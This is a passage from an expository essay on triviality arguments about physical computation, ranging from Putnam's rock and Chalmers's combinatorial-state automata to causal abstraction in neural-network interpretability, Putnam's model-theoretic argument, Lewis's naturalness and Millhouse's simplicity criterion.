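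Chalmers shows that if a CSA's parts don't have to correspond to separate physical regions, any system that implements the corresponding FSA also implements the CSA. The physical counterpart of "part i has value j" can be defined as being in any one of the physical states that map to an FSA state in which part i has value j. The system then meets the conditions for the CSA because the FSA's table already contains the right transitions. Without the requirement of separate regions, a scratched rock containing some uranium would implement every CSA that has no inputs.

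However, the condition also seems to exclude some ordinary computers. In a computer with virtual memory, the operating system moves data between physical locations as space becomes free, and uses pointers to track where each item is. The item stays the same part of the computation even though it has no fixed region. Sprevak adds the example of radio signals, which can carry different values through the same space at different frequencies. He also mentions the mercury delay lines of early computers, which stored data as pulses travelling through the same tube, distinguished by their timing.

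Chalmers suggests treating virtual memory in two stages. The computer implements a complicated CSA whose parts are the physical memory cells, including those that hold the pointers. A purely mathematical relation then connects this CSA to the simpler one the programmer has in mind. This suits pointers well because there is a definite rule for following them. But the relation also needs limits, because if it could group the complicated CSA's states in any way, a roll of paper could again count as three lamps.

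### Bordering regions

Sprevak argues that the condition is also too weak. He picks several neighbouring regions of an ordinary object, such as three lumps within a rock. Each lump is an open system, so by Putnam's theorem it goes through the states of whatever FSA we choose. The lumps also affect one another where they touch, and Sprevak treats whatever happens at these borders as inputs and outputs, under any mapping we like. We can then group the states of each lump so that the rock as a whole maps to [0, 1, 0] in one minute and [1, 0, 0] in the next. The three parts of the tally machine are then in separate regions that physically influence one another.

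So far this matches only a trace. Sprevak says adding strong conditionals is not hard, but he doesn't show how, and Chalmers's arguments suggest that it is hard. A lump that contained only a clock and a dial would go on to its next state whatever its neighbours did, so it could not implement a part whose next value depends on theirs. To respond to every difference in its neighbours, the lump could store everything that reaches it from them. But their states would include what they had stored from it, and the records would triple at every step, like Chalmers's strings. The lumps could avoid this by passing each other simple "on" and "off" signals and adding up the ones they received, but a rock that did this would really be working like the tally machine.

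Sprevak's construction therefore seems to leave Chalmers's main result standing. His other point is harder to answer. He agrees with Chalmers that distinct parts of a computation should correspond to independent physical components, and thinks this idea begins to answer Putnam. But if separate regions are too strict a test of independence, we need a better one that doesn't depend on what we choose to treat as independent. Sprevak thinks the test should concern what the physical features represent.

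### Changing only the outer layer

In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith summarises his 2009 article on triviality arguments as a dilemma. The functional descriptions most functionalists have in mind either apply trivially to any complex system or only describe behaviour. In *The Swapping Constraint*, Schiller reconstructs Godfrey-Smith's argument using his example of a Coke machine.

A Coke costs 15 cents, and the machine accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins. It has three states, for 0, 5 or 10 cents received so far. After each coin it gives out nothing, a Coke, or a Coke and 5 cents in change. For example, a 10-cent coin moves it from the 5-cent state to the 0-cent state and produces a Coke.

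We could instead drop the coins into a bucket of water. Each coin leaves the water in a new physical state and makes a distinct pattern of ripples, which disturbs the air above. Suppose we add a device that detects these disturbances and releases a Coke, a Coke and change, or nothing. There are fourteen possible sequences of one to three coins, so the device has to sort fourteen patterns into three groups. The bucket then sells Coke correctly, and we can group the states of the water so that they map to 0, 5 and 10 cents with the right transitions.

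Only the layer between the water and the world has changed. Godfrey-Smith calls this the transducer layer. In a human being it includes the retina, which converts light into nerve signals. He argues that changing only this layer could turn any sufficiently complex system into one that behaves exactly like an intelligent agent and whose inner states have the matching functional organisation.

This is awkward for functionalists, who usually locate the mind in the system behind the eyes and muscles. Someone who receives an artificial retina had a mind before the operation. If a bucket of water needs only a new outer layer to have a person's functional organisation, it is hard to see how that organisation could distinguish a system with a mind from a bucket of water.

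One may object that the device on the bucket does all the computing. Its designer has to know how much money each ripple pattern stands for, and the number of patterns roughly doubles with each extra coin. The bucket is also unreliable, because the same coins would make different ripples if a lorry drove past. Godfrey-Smith assumes very similar coins and a uniform way of dropping them, but the water would also need protection from other disturbances. These objections count against this particular bucket, but they don't identify a condition on implementation that a better-protected one would fail. As Godfrey-Smith points out, functionalists usually want loose conditions, so that minds can be made of many different materials.

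Schiller proposes to exclude the bucket by requiring that two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing what the system does. A real vending machine is empty whether it has received a 10-cent coin and a 5-cent coin or three 5-cent coins, and the two states are interchangeable. If we swapped the corresponding states of the water, later coins would make ripples that the device was not set up to sort.

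### Parts that grow old together

Schiller notes that the structure of Godfrey-Smith's argument extends to CSAs, so requiring separate parts may not be enough of a defence, even though a single bucket has none. Three tanks of water could serve as the three parts of the tally machine, with every input disturbing all three. Each tank goes into a different state after each sequence of inputs, so we can group its states to match the values of one part.

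This repeats the attempt with three rolls of paper, which failed only because the conditionals covered combinations from different histories. On a weaker reading, the parts need to work together only in the combinations that the system's own history could produce, and the tanks meet this requirement.

Chalmers replied to Godfrey-Smith that his own condition is stronger than this. It requires any physical state that stands for a value of one part to give the right result when combined with any physical states that stand for values of the other parts.

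Godfrey-Smith replies that this requirement is too strong because physical systems age. Under Chalmers's reading, a system would have to work properly with one part in a condition typical of early in its life and the others in conditions typical of late in its life. But a clock can keep time for fifty years as its gears wear down together, even if a gear in its original condition might jam against the worn ones. Godfrey-Smith accepts that ageing often changes which CSA a system implements, but he thinks a system can surely keep implementing the same one while its material changes.

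The ageing example does not rescue the tanks or the rolls, though. One could require parts to work together only if their conditions come from the same stage of the system's life. The gears would pass, since all would be fifty years old. The rolls would still fail, because the records in the combination they failed on, 00 with 11 and 00, are all two inputs long. Chalmers's strings would also still triple, since all the strings at a given step have the same length.

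Learning is a more serious difficulty for Chalmers than wear. The regions of a brain adjust to one another through experience, so two possible lives could leave the same region very different at the same age. Suppose a person could have grown up speaking either Japanese or Spanish. A language area shaped by one childhood might not work with the rest of a brain shaped by the other. If the condition covers such combinations, a human brain may not implement the CSA that was supposed to describe it. To exclude them, Chalmers would need to explain why a brain's history may limit which states have to work together when the history of a roll of paper may not.

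## Mapping any algorithm onto a neural network

Chalmers's conditions cover combinations of states that a brain may never reach, and nobody can put a living brain into those combinations. Artificial neural networks are easier to study because researchers can record and replace any of their activations, the numbers a network passes through its layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this to find out which algorithms trained networks run. They have encountered a triviality problem of their own and measured it.

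### Swapping activations

Many of these researchers define implementation by causal abstraction. A network implements an algorithm, on this definition, if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations has the effect the algorithm predicts. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose this definition for brains as well as networks.

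Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the same relation holds within each pair. A pair of triangles and a pair of circles call for a "yes", because the objects match in both pairs. So do a triangle with a square and a circle with a star, because the objects differ in both. One algorithm, here called the pairs algorithm, works out whether the first pair matches (variable B₁) and whether the second pair matches (variable B₂), and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

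Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations in a network stand for B₁. She runs the network on two triangles and two circles, and then on a triangle and a square followed by two circles. In an interchange intervention, she copies the activations for B₁ from the second run into the first and lets the network finish. If she is right, the network should now answer "no", although its input was two matching pairs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does when its own variables are swapped in the same way. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores about 50%.

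The test is a form of the counterfactual requirement, since it combines activations from different inputs in ways the network may never produce by itself. It is weaker than Chalmers's version because it uses only values that some input or earlier swap produces. The three rolls of paper would still fail it, because they gave the wrong result when their contents came from different histories.

In a hand-built network, separate neurons can stand for separate variables. Geiger and his co-authors describe one in which two neurons compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, replacing negative results with 0. The two neurons hold equal values only if x₁ = x₂, so together they stand for B₁. In trained networks, information about one variable usually spreads over many neurons. A method called distributed alignment search therefore rotates a layer's space of activations, so that each new coordinate is a weighted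 sum of the old ones, then swaps some of the new coordinates and rotates back. In earlier work with other colleagues, Geiger could not match B₁ and B₂ to sets of neurons in a network trained on the pairs task, but could match them after a rotation.

Recoding drops Chalmers's requirement that each part of the computation have its own region, since each new coordinate may depend on every neuron in the layer. The definition of causal abstraction also allows any reversible recoding, not just rotations, so long as one can recover the activations from the new coordinates.

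### Every algorithm with the right answers

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a further restriction the test is nearly empty. If a network gives the right answers on a task, then for every algorithm that also gives the right answers, some reversible recoding of the layers makes every interchange intervention succeed. The proof needs four more assumptions:

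- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some activations would make the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough for each variable of the algorithm to have its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.

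These assumptions are fairly mild. The paper includes a proof that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely meet the condition on distinct activations before training, if activations are exact real numbers. In a small trained network, no two of 1,280,000 random inputs produced identical activations. The condition on answers can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though this seems to be rare in practice.

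The pairs task shows how the proof works. We number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, then take a layer with three neurons and recode it so that input n has the coordinates (n, n, n). The first coordinate is for B₁, the second is for B₂, and the third is spare. We read off B₁ by looking up whether the first pair in input n matches, and B₂ by looking up whether the second pair does.

Let input 1 be the two triangles and two circles, and input 2 the triangle and square followed by two circles. Swapping B₁ from input 2 into the run on input 1 gives (2, 1, 1). No input produces these coordinates, so we may translate them back into any activations that are not already in use. We choose activations that make the rest of the network answer "no", which exist by the assumption about answers. Small enough changes to these activations leave the answer the same, so there are uncountably many to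 choose from, while swaps can produce only countably many mixtures. We treat the other layers the same way, and the spare coordinates carry the record forward.

Each coordinate in this construction is an input memory, as in Chalmers's repair of Putnam's second theorem, with much the same result. The record always fits, unlike in Chalmers's strings, because a real number has infinitely many digits. But actual computers store activations with limited precision. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, fewer than the number of seven-letter strings, so a single neuron could not hold a different value for every text. A variable could occupy several neurons, which raises the limit but does not remove it.

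Copeland's objection to the labelled wall also applies here. The network answers "no" after the swap because whoever built the recoding worked out what the algorithm would answer for that mixture and chose activations that produce that answer. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

### Networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable recoding exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test whether one could be found, Sutter and his co-authors trained recodings on examples of swaps while keeping the network under study fixed. They compared linear recodings with non-linear ones, which were themselves small reversible neural networks.

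The network for the pairs task had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and answered more than 99% of questions correctly. With linear recodings, accuracy for the pairs algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that B₁ and B₂ are present early in the network and disappear later. With the non-linear recoding, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

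Another experiment used a network trained to run a known algorithm. The task is to answer "yes" if the middle of three pairs matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm, And-Or-And, works out whether the first and middle pairs both match, then whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either result is positive. The other, And-Or, works out whether at least one outer pair matches and answers "yes" if the middle pair also matches. The table gives approximate interchange-intervention accuracies from the second layer, where training had placed the variables.

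| Network trained to run | Algorithm tested | Linear recoding | Non-linear recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 75% | nearly 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 65% | 100% |

The linear recoding identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear one could hardly tell the algorithms apart. The more powerful method therefore missed a fact, at least about how the network had been trained.

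The researchers studied Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each model receives a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but with a non-linear recoding, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to do the task at about step 3,000 of training, but the most complex recoding scored close to 100% from the start. The accuracy of a linear recoding roughly followed the model's own progress and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

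These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained model hasn't learned the rule for picking out the right name, so the rule must come from the recoding. The model contributes only activations that preserve information about the sentence, and a way of turning some activations into each answer.

Even the non-linear recoding failed on one of five separately trained copies of the largest model, perhaps because the recoding needed more training. On the pairs task, all the recodings scored about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in one step. The non-linear recoding could memorise 1,000 swaps for this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but when trained on 1,280,000 it scored no more than 55% on those same examples. Geiger and colleagues cite this difficulty as a sign of how complex the maps must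 be, but the other two algorithms tested on that task gave near-perfect scores.

### Limiting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear recodings, as most published work does. One reason is that the next part of the system can probably easily use any information that a linear map can extract from a layer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, still searches for variables with linear maps. *Parasite Features* (2026) defines one notion of abstraction relative to a chosen family of reversible maps, so whether a network implements an algorithm depends on the family.

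Networks may not encode everything linearly. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can store it in a form that no linear map recovers. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week around a circle. Sutter et al. count this as evidence against linear encoding, while Geiger et al. describe it as a multidimensional linear feature and know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. If such variables exist, researchers who allow only linear maps will miss algorithms that the network runs, while those who allow every map will find algorithms that it doesn't run. Sutter et al. call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

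Even a strict limit on the map may leave several algorithms that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on Boolean functions and searched them exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested two candidate algorithms, matching variables to sets of neurons without first recoding the layers. Both had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, each in several places in the network. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few swaps that could expose a wrong algorithm, and larger tasks may rule out more algorithms. But the result shows that the problem doesn't come only from exotic recodings. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether to look for stricter criteria or to accept several explanations of one network, as long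 as each lets us predict or control what it does.

### New inputs

Geiger and his co-authors accept Sutter's theorem but still define implementation without restricting the map. They consider a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and copies that answer to its output. The circuit has no separate part for B₂, but one can recover B₂ from the other two values, since it equals B₁ if the answer is "yes" and differs from B₁ if the answer is "no". By their definition, the circuit implements the pairs algorithm. The swaps are awkward, however, because changing B₁ while leaving B₂ alone requires setting the first value and also rebuilding the part that computes the answer so that it depends only on the second pair.

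Many people would deny that this circuit runs the pairs algorithm. Geiger and his co-authors suggest that these people are judging whether the algorithm is a good explanation of the circuit. The map is enough for someone who only wants to control this one circuit on a fixed list of inputs. Usually, though, we want to know what a system will do with inputs that nobody has tried. If a child passes the test with shapes and faces because she uses the pairs algorithm, she should also pass it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. We can't predict anything about arrows from a map that gives an arbitrary number to each old input. Geiger and his co-authors also cite experiments in which variables located by linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

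Networks differ from Putnam's rock, whose mapping has no consequences beyond a single run. A network has real inputs and outputs and, once training ends, fixed weights, so a map fitted to some inputs can turn out to be wrong on others. Sutter and his co-authors tested this with the largest Pythia model. In their main experiments, the test sentences were new to the recoding but could contain names from the training sentences, and the untrained model passed. With entirely different names, the non-linear recoding failed on the untrained model but remained perfect on the trained one, where the linear recoding did reasonably well.

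This result comes from one task and one size of model, and it changed with how unfamiliar the test sentences were. Causal abstraction doesn't specify how unfamiliar they should be. A recoding powerful enough to learn the general rule, and trained on enough names, might pass with new names even on an untrained model, because the recoding would be doing the task itself. Researchers can test for this by fitting the same kind of recoding to an untrained copy of the network and checking whether it does as well.

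## What the theorem shares with Putnam's model-theoretic argument

A flexible enough recoding can fit an algorithm to a neural network that doesn't run it. Putnam had made a similar point about language some years before his theorem about rocks. In papers from 1977 onwards and in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, he argued that even if everything we say is true, that doesn't settle what our words refer to. Philosophers call this the model-theoretic argument, after model theory, the branch of logic that studies which sentences are true or false under different assignments of meaning.

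### Shuffling three objects

An interpretation of a simple language assigns an object to each name, a set of objects to each noun, and a set of ordered pairs to a word like "on". Suppose the world contains only a cat called Nana, a mat and a cherry, and Nana is on the mat. We can make a new interpretation from the usual one by replacing the cat with the cherry, the cherry with the mat, and the mat with the cat wherever they occur.

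| Word | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Nana | the cat | the cherry |
| cat | the cat | the cherry |
| mat | the mat | the cat |
| cherry | the cherry | the mat |
| on | (cat, mat) | (cherry, cat) |

"Nana is on a mat" is true under the usual interpretation because the pair (cat, mat) belongs to the set for "on". It is also true under the shuffled interpretation, where "Nana" refers to the cherry, "mat" applies only to the cat, and the new set for "on" contains the pair (cherry, cat). "A cherry is on a mat" is false under both interpretations.

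Every other sentence also keeps its truth value. The truth of a simple sentence depends only on whether certain objects or pairs belong to certain sets, and the shuffle makes the same replacements everywhere. Longer sentences get their truth values from simpler ones, and "every" and "some" still range over the same three objects. Three objects have six arrangements, so the usual interpretation has five alternatives. Ten objects would give more than three and a half million alternatives.

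One might object that no cherry is on a cat, and that the shuffle works only because we let "on" stand for an arbitrary list of pairs. The list also fits only one situation. If Nana got off the mat, the usual interpretation would make "Nana is on a mat" false, but the fixed list would still make it true. Putnam's best-known example avoids both problems, because "on" keeps its ordinary meaning and the new meanings of "cat" and "mat" depend on the situation:

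- If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.
- If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words have their usual meanings.
- In every other situation, the words refer to things that are never on one another, such as cherries and quarks.

Under this reinterpretation, "A cat is on a mat" keeps its usual truth value in every possible situation, even though "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world, where there are cherries on trees. Putnam proved that one can reinterpret a whole language so that every sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. The example improves on the simple shuffle by covering situations that never arise, much as Chalmers's clock and dial improve on the original rock.

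Putnam used the result as a reductio of metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could ever set, might be false (PhilPapers, *The Model Theoretic Argument*). He was not suggesting that we might really be talking about cherries. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reconstructs the argument. Suppose that an interpretation is correct simply because it makes our whole theory of the world true. A consistent theory is true of at least one collection of objects, and we can copy that arrangement onto any other collection with enough members. Almost any consistent theory would then be true of almost any world, and an ideal theory could be wrong only about how many things there are. Lewis finds this incredible and concludes that something besides the truth of our theory must constrain what words refer to.

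### Newman's objection to Russell

Lewis notes that the mathematician Max Newman had anticipated the argument half a century earlier. Newman was criticising Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), in which Russell held that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. When we hear notes of different pitches, for example, we can infer that their causes form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but not what that respect is. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compares such knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

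Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between any two acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure as the group.

Suppose four people form a ring in which each knows exactly two of the others. Any four objects also form a ring under some relation. For a spoon, a lake, a bus and Mars, one such relation holds between spoon and lake, lake and bus, bus and Mars, and Mars and spoon, and between no other pairs. So if we learn that *some* relation arranges four things in a ring, we learn only that there are four of them. Newman concluded that if we knew only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we could discover nothing about the world except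 how many things it contains.

Newman's own example is a relation that holds between x and y when x is one particular object and y is a second, a third or a fourth. It is as disjunctive as the rock's state "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇". He expected Russell's defenders to reply that only real relations should count. He thought they would eventually have to separate important relations from trivial ones, a much less tenable distinction.

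He also pointed out that a claim about structure does have content when it concerns the structure that a given, definite relation sets up. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* uses a similar contrast to separate two readings of Russell. If Russell meant only that there are some relations with a certain structure, we know only how many things there are. But if we know the structure of the relations between things, our knowledge is far from trivial, even if we don't know what the things are.

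### What the rock keeps fixed

The simple mapping account makes the kind of claim that Newman criticised, because it requires only that some way of sorting physical states gives them the automaton's structure. Any seven different states in a row can be labelled A, B, A, B, A, B, A, whether they belong to a rock, a burning candle or a cooling pan.

But we have less freedom with the rock than with language. When we shuffled the cat, the mat and the cherry, we changed the meaning of "on" to match, so all six arrangements preserved every truth value. The corresponding relation in the rock is "is followed by", and we can't change that, because the rock went through s₁, s₂ and s₃ in that order. There are 128 ways to label seven interval states with A and B, and only two, ABABABA and BABABAB, fit the alternator's table. If we exchange s₂ and s₃ in Putnam's mapping, the rock goes through A, A, B,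 B, A, B, A, which violates the table at the first step.

The order of the states rules out nearly every mapping, but by Putnam's theorem at least one always remains. Whether a mapping exists therefore depends only on whether the system goes through enough different states, much as whether Newman's relation exists depends only on the number of objects.

If implementation requires strong conditionals, a mapping must fit the laws of nature as well as the actual order of events. Even then, having enough states is nearly sufficient for a device that gives the right outputs to implement a finite-state automaton, as in the input memory example.

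Having many states is not enough to implement a CSA. The three rolls of paper could be in far more combinations than the tally machine's eight states, but they failed to implement it because no roll responded to the others. A system of realistic size can implement a complex CSA only if its parts affect one another as the rules require.

One can also fix what the labels mean. In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla describes an elevator controller with four states, one for each combination of first or second floor and open or closed door. A wall can't implement this machine, whatever the pattern of its molecules, because it has no door and doesn't travel between floors. He also holds that a system implements a program for calculating the greatest common divisor of two numbers only if parts of the system represent numbers. He concedes that this doesn't help with machines whose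 states are defined entirely by their place in the table. Functionalists often define inner mental states this way, so they need some other limit on the mapping.

### Natural and unnatural states

Lewis's answer to Putnam is that some things and classes are more natural than others, and so better suited to be what a word refers to. The class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, which is more natural than the class of green things. The class of grue things is less natural still, where "grue" is an invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Most classes are far more miscellaneous than that. Lewis credits the idea of restricting reference in this way to G. H. Merrill, who treated naturalness as all or nothing, whereas Lewis makes it a matter of degree. The most natural properties are the fundamental ones that physics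 discovers, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to these.

On this measure, the shuffled interpretations and Putnam's rock both do badly. We can define the light switch's "lamp off" state briefly, as having an open circuit, but to define the rock's state a, we would have to specify the exact total states it went through during four separate minutes. Rescorla reports that Copeland, Scheutz and Godfrey-Smith all recommend that formal states correspond to natural physical states, not gerrymandered ones.

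In his 1996 paper, Chalmers declined to rely on this objection. He thought that the distinction between natural and unnatural states must be objective if having a mind is an objective matter, and he doubted that any objective distinction could support the objection. According to Rescorla, Chalmers had tentatively agreed by 2012 that the requirement had attractive features.

Lewis's ranking of properties by naturalness is meant to be objective, but naturalness comes in degrees. This causes little trouble in a theory of reference. Lewis thinks the right interpretation best balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of our theory, and he accepts that this leaves some words slightly indeterminate. If implementation came in degrees too, it could be indeterminate whether some systems had minds. Someone who thinks that consciousness comes in degrees might accept this, but others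 will find it hard to believe.

Applying Lewis's answer to rocks instead of words raises a further difficulty. A word refers to the best candidate, even if that candidate is rather poor. But some mapping from a rock to WordStar will always be the best available, so by the same rule the rock would still run WordStar. We therefore need a minimum standard of naturalness, and it can't be too high. When a document in a laptop's text editor contains the word "cat", the letters may be stored at any of a great many addresses, and the corresponding arrangements of charge have little in common physically. The standard would have to allow a mapping that groups these arrangements together but rule out the rock's mapping. Some philosophers have tried to set the standard by measuring how simple a mapping is.

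### "Just more theory"

Many philosophers hold that causes fix what words refer to. On this view, "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, regularly cause us to use the word. Putnam answered that this is just more theory. The causal account is itself a set of sentences containing the word "causes", which we can reinterpret along with "cat". The sentence "Cats cause our uses of the word 'cat'" will then be true even if "cat" refers to cherries.

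Lewis replies that an interpretation can make the theory of a constraint true without obeying the constraint. If reference requires a causal connection, an interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries is wrong because cherries don't have that connection with our use of the word. It is wrong even if it makes the sentence "Reference requires a causal connection" true.

Lewis explains why Putnam's answer can still seem unbeatable. Each time we state a constraint, Putnam can ask what fixes the meaning of the words we used to state it. We can't win an argument under these rules, but what we said may still be true, and the constraint may be what gave our words their meaning. Lewis also traces the answer to a deeper mistake, the idea that our intentions determine how words refer. If they did, any constraint on reference would be one more thing we say or think. He replies that what we say and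 think doesn't even determine how reference is fixed.

Putnam's answer is weaker still against a causal condition on implementation. Someone who asks whether the rock's state a causes state b wants to know, for example, whether the rock would still have gone into b if a lorry had driven past, not what the word "causes" refers to. If reinterpreting "causes" could show that the rock meets the condition, reinterpreting "door" could show that Searle's wall is an elevator. Putnam's theorem also depends on words with fixed meanings, since he argues from the premises that fields are continuous and that nothing blocks gravity. In the proof, he takes the causal condition literally and tries to show that the rock meets it. His answer would have some force if causation depended on what people think or mean, a worry Chrisley attributes to Brian Smith.

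### Which grouping does physics prefer?

Naturalness and causal conditions are meant to rule out the claim that nearly everything implements nearly every computation. Hemmo and Shenker argue from a weaker claim, which they call the Multiple-Computations Theorem: some systems complex enough to compute implement more than one computation during the same process, even on stricter definitions of implementation. Shagrir's electrical gate shows why the stricter definitions don't rule this out. "Above 5 volts" and "above 2.5 volts" are equally natural, and the gate responds to voltages just as reliably whether we read it as AND or as OR.

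Hemmo and Shenker explain the theorem through statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of large bodies by the motions of their particles. They call a system's exact condition its microstate, which is what Putnam called a maximal state. A macrostate is a set of microstates that share some feature, such as a volume or a way of distributing energy among particles. There are infinitely many ways to sort microstates into macrostates. On their account, a system implements a computation if the changes in its microstate are in "harmony" with one of these sortings. Putnam started with the changes in the rock and looked for a sorting that fitted them, whereas computer engineers usually start with a sorting and build a machine to fit it. For example, they choose pixels of sizes and colours that human eyes can detect.

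In their view, physics gives no reason to prefer one sorting to another. Some sortings reveal regularities such as the gas laws and others look cumbersome, but all are equally real. Lewis disagrees, because he thinks physicalists should take physics at face value, as discovering which properties are fundamental. The two views are compatible about mass and charge, because these help make up the microstate that every sorting starts from. They conflict over the sortings, which Lewis would rank by the length of their definitions. But his ranking doesn't help with the gate, because the two dividing lines have equally short definitions.

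Hemmo and Shenker argue that a system's surroundings don't by themselves single out one computation. A voltmeter connected to a laptop responds to voltage and not to colour, which may seem to make voltage special relative to the meter. But the meter is a physical system too, and we can sort its states in many ways. Some of its features are correlated with the laptop's through electromagnetic forces, and others through gravity. Something must then single out the electromagnetic features, and if that is another device, the same question arises about it.

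They stop this regress by identifying mental states with physical features of the brain. If a feature of someone's brain is their experience of looking at a laptop, then the laptop's features that correlate with that brain feature determine which computation the person sees the laptop perform. Which computation stands out depends on an observer, as in Searle's view, but here the observer's contribution is a physical fact.

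One may still ask why the experience is identical with this feature of the brain and not another. Hemmo and Shenker offer the identity as a hypothesis, and admit that the feature is otherwise on a par with the rest. A functionalist could likewise hypothesise that the experience is identical with a certain causal organisation. Hemmo and Shenker reply that if a mollusc and a mammal can both be in pain without sharing any physical feature, something must determine which physical states count as pain. If a physical fact determines it, the two animals share a physical feature after all. If not, there are non-physical facts about pain, and physicalism is false.

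A functionalist can reply that the mollusc and the mammal do share a physical feature, namely the way their inner states cause one another. This reply assumes there is a fact about how a system's states are organised, which a good condition on implementation could supply. But even under a good condition, one brain might, like Shagrir's gate, have two such organisations at once, and so two minds.

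## Restrictions on the mapping and what each costs

A condition on implementation should rule out mapping a rock to a word processor but allow mapping a laptop to one. Requiring the map to use separate physical regions, to use natural physical states, or to be linear partly achieves this, but each requirement may also rule out systems that do compute. Other proposals limit the map's length, how much of the computation it may do, or the kinds of physical system it may apply to.

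Two difficulties recur. If a condition comes in degrees, a computational functionalist has to choose a cutoff or accept that a system can have a mind to some extent. If a condition mentions purposes, observers or meanings, it may assume what a theory of mind is supposed to explain. Coelho Mollo reports in *Against Computational Perspectivalism* that philosophers often consider a naturalistic account of computation, one that fits within natural science, crucial to cognitive science as a whole.

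### Short maps

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, treats an interpretation of a physical system as a pair of maps, one from the system's physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the other from the machine's inputs to interventions on the system, such as pressing a key. The interpretation has to support counterfactuals, and Millhouse then compares rival interpretations by their simplicity. He measures this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

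A short argument shows why length matters. Let P be a complete description of a physical system, including the laws it obeys. Let M be an automaton's table, and let f be a map under which the system satisfies all the strong conditionals for M. Let K(M) be the length of the shortest program that produces M, and K(M | P) the length of the shortest program that produces M given P.

Anyone who has P and f can reconstruct M. They choose a formal state and an input, find a physical state that f maps to that formal state, and use the laws to calculate where the system goes next. Then they check which formal state f assigns to the result. This gives one line of the table, and repeating it for every state and input gives the rest. So a program that produces f from P, together with this procedure, produces M from P:

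K(M | P) ≤ K(f | P) + c

The constant c is the length of the procedure, which is the same for every system and every machine. So K(f | P) is at least K(M | P) − c, which means the map must contain any information about the machine that the system lacks.

Suppose M is a large inputless automaton with an irregular table, and its shortest description takes a million bytes. A scratched rock containing some uranium carries practically no information about M, so any map from the rock to M also takes about a million bytes. The clock-and-dial map takes hardly more than that, because it consists of M and a brief instruction to label each clock state and dial setting by following M's table. A laptop that runs M has the table stored in its memory, so K(M | P) is small. Its map has to specify which voltages count as 1s and how the memory is laid out, which might take a few thousand bytes.

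An absolute limit on length would work badly, since the rock's map to the alternator is shorter than the laptop's map to M. A map's length therefore has to be judged relative to the machine, as Millhouse (2018) explains in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*. The laptop's map is hundreds of times shorter than M, but the rock's map is no shorter than the alternator. The inequality holds however a construction works, so the map also contains the machine in the cases of the roll of paper, the strings that triple, and the recodings that found algorithms in untrained networks.

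Joslin argued in 2006 that features such as virtual memory make the maps for real computers very complex, which suggests that ordinary computers might fail this test as well. Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity. The reply is convincing for pointers, because they are part of the system and the map needs only a short rule for following them. A limit on length handles pointers better than a requirement of separate regions does.

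Joslin also imagined a harmless computer virus that calculates digits of π for a few steps on one machine, then moves to another and takes the digits with it. Millhouse thinks a simplicity criterion would identify the right computation on each machine. It is a further question what makes the steps on different machines one continuing computation, and he believes nobody writing about implementation had explored it.

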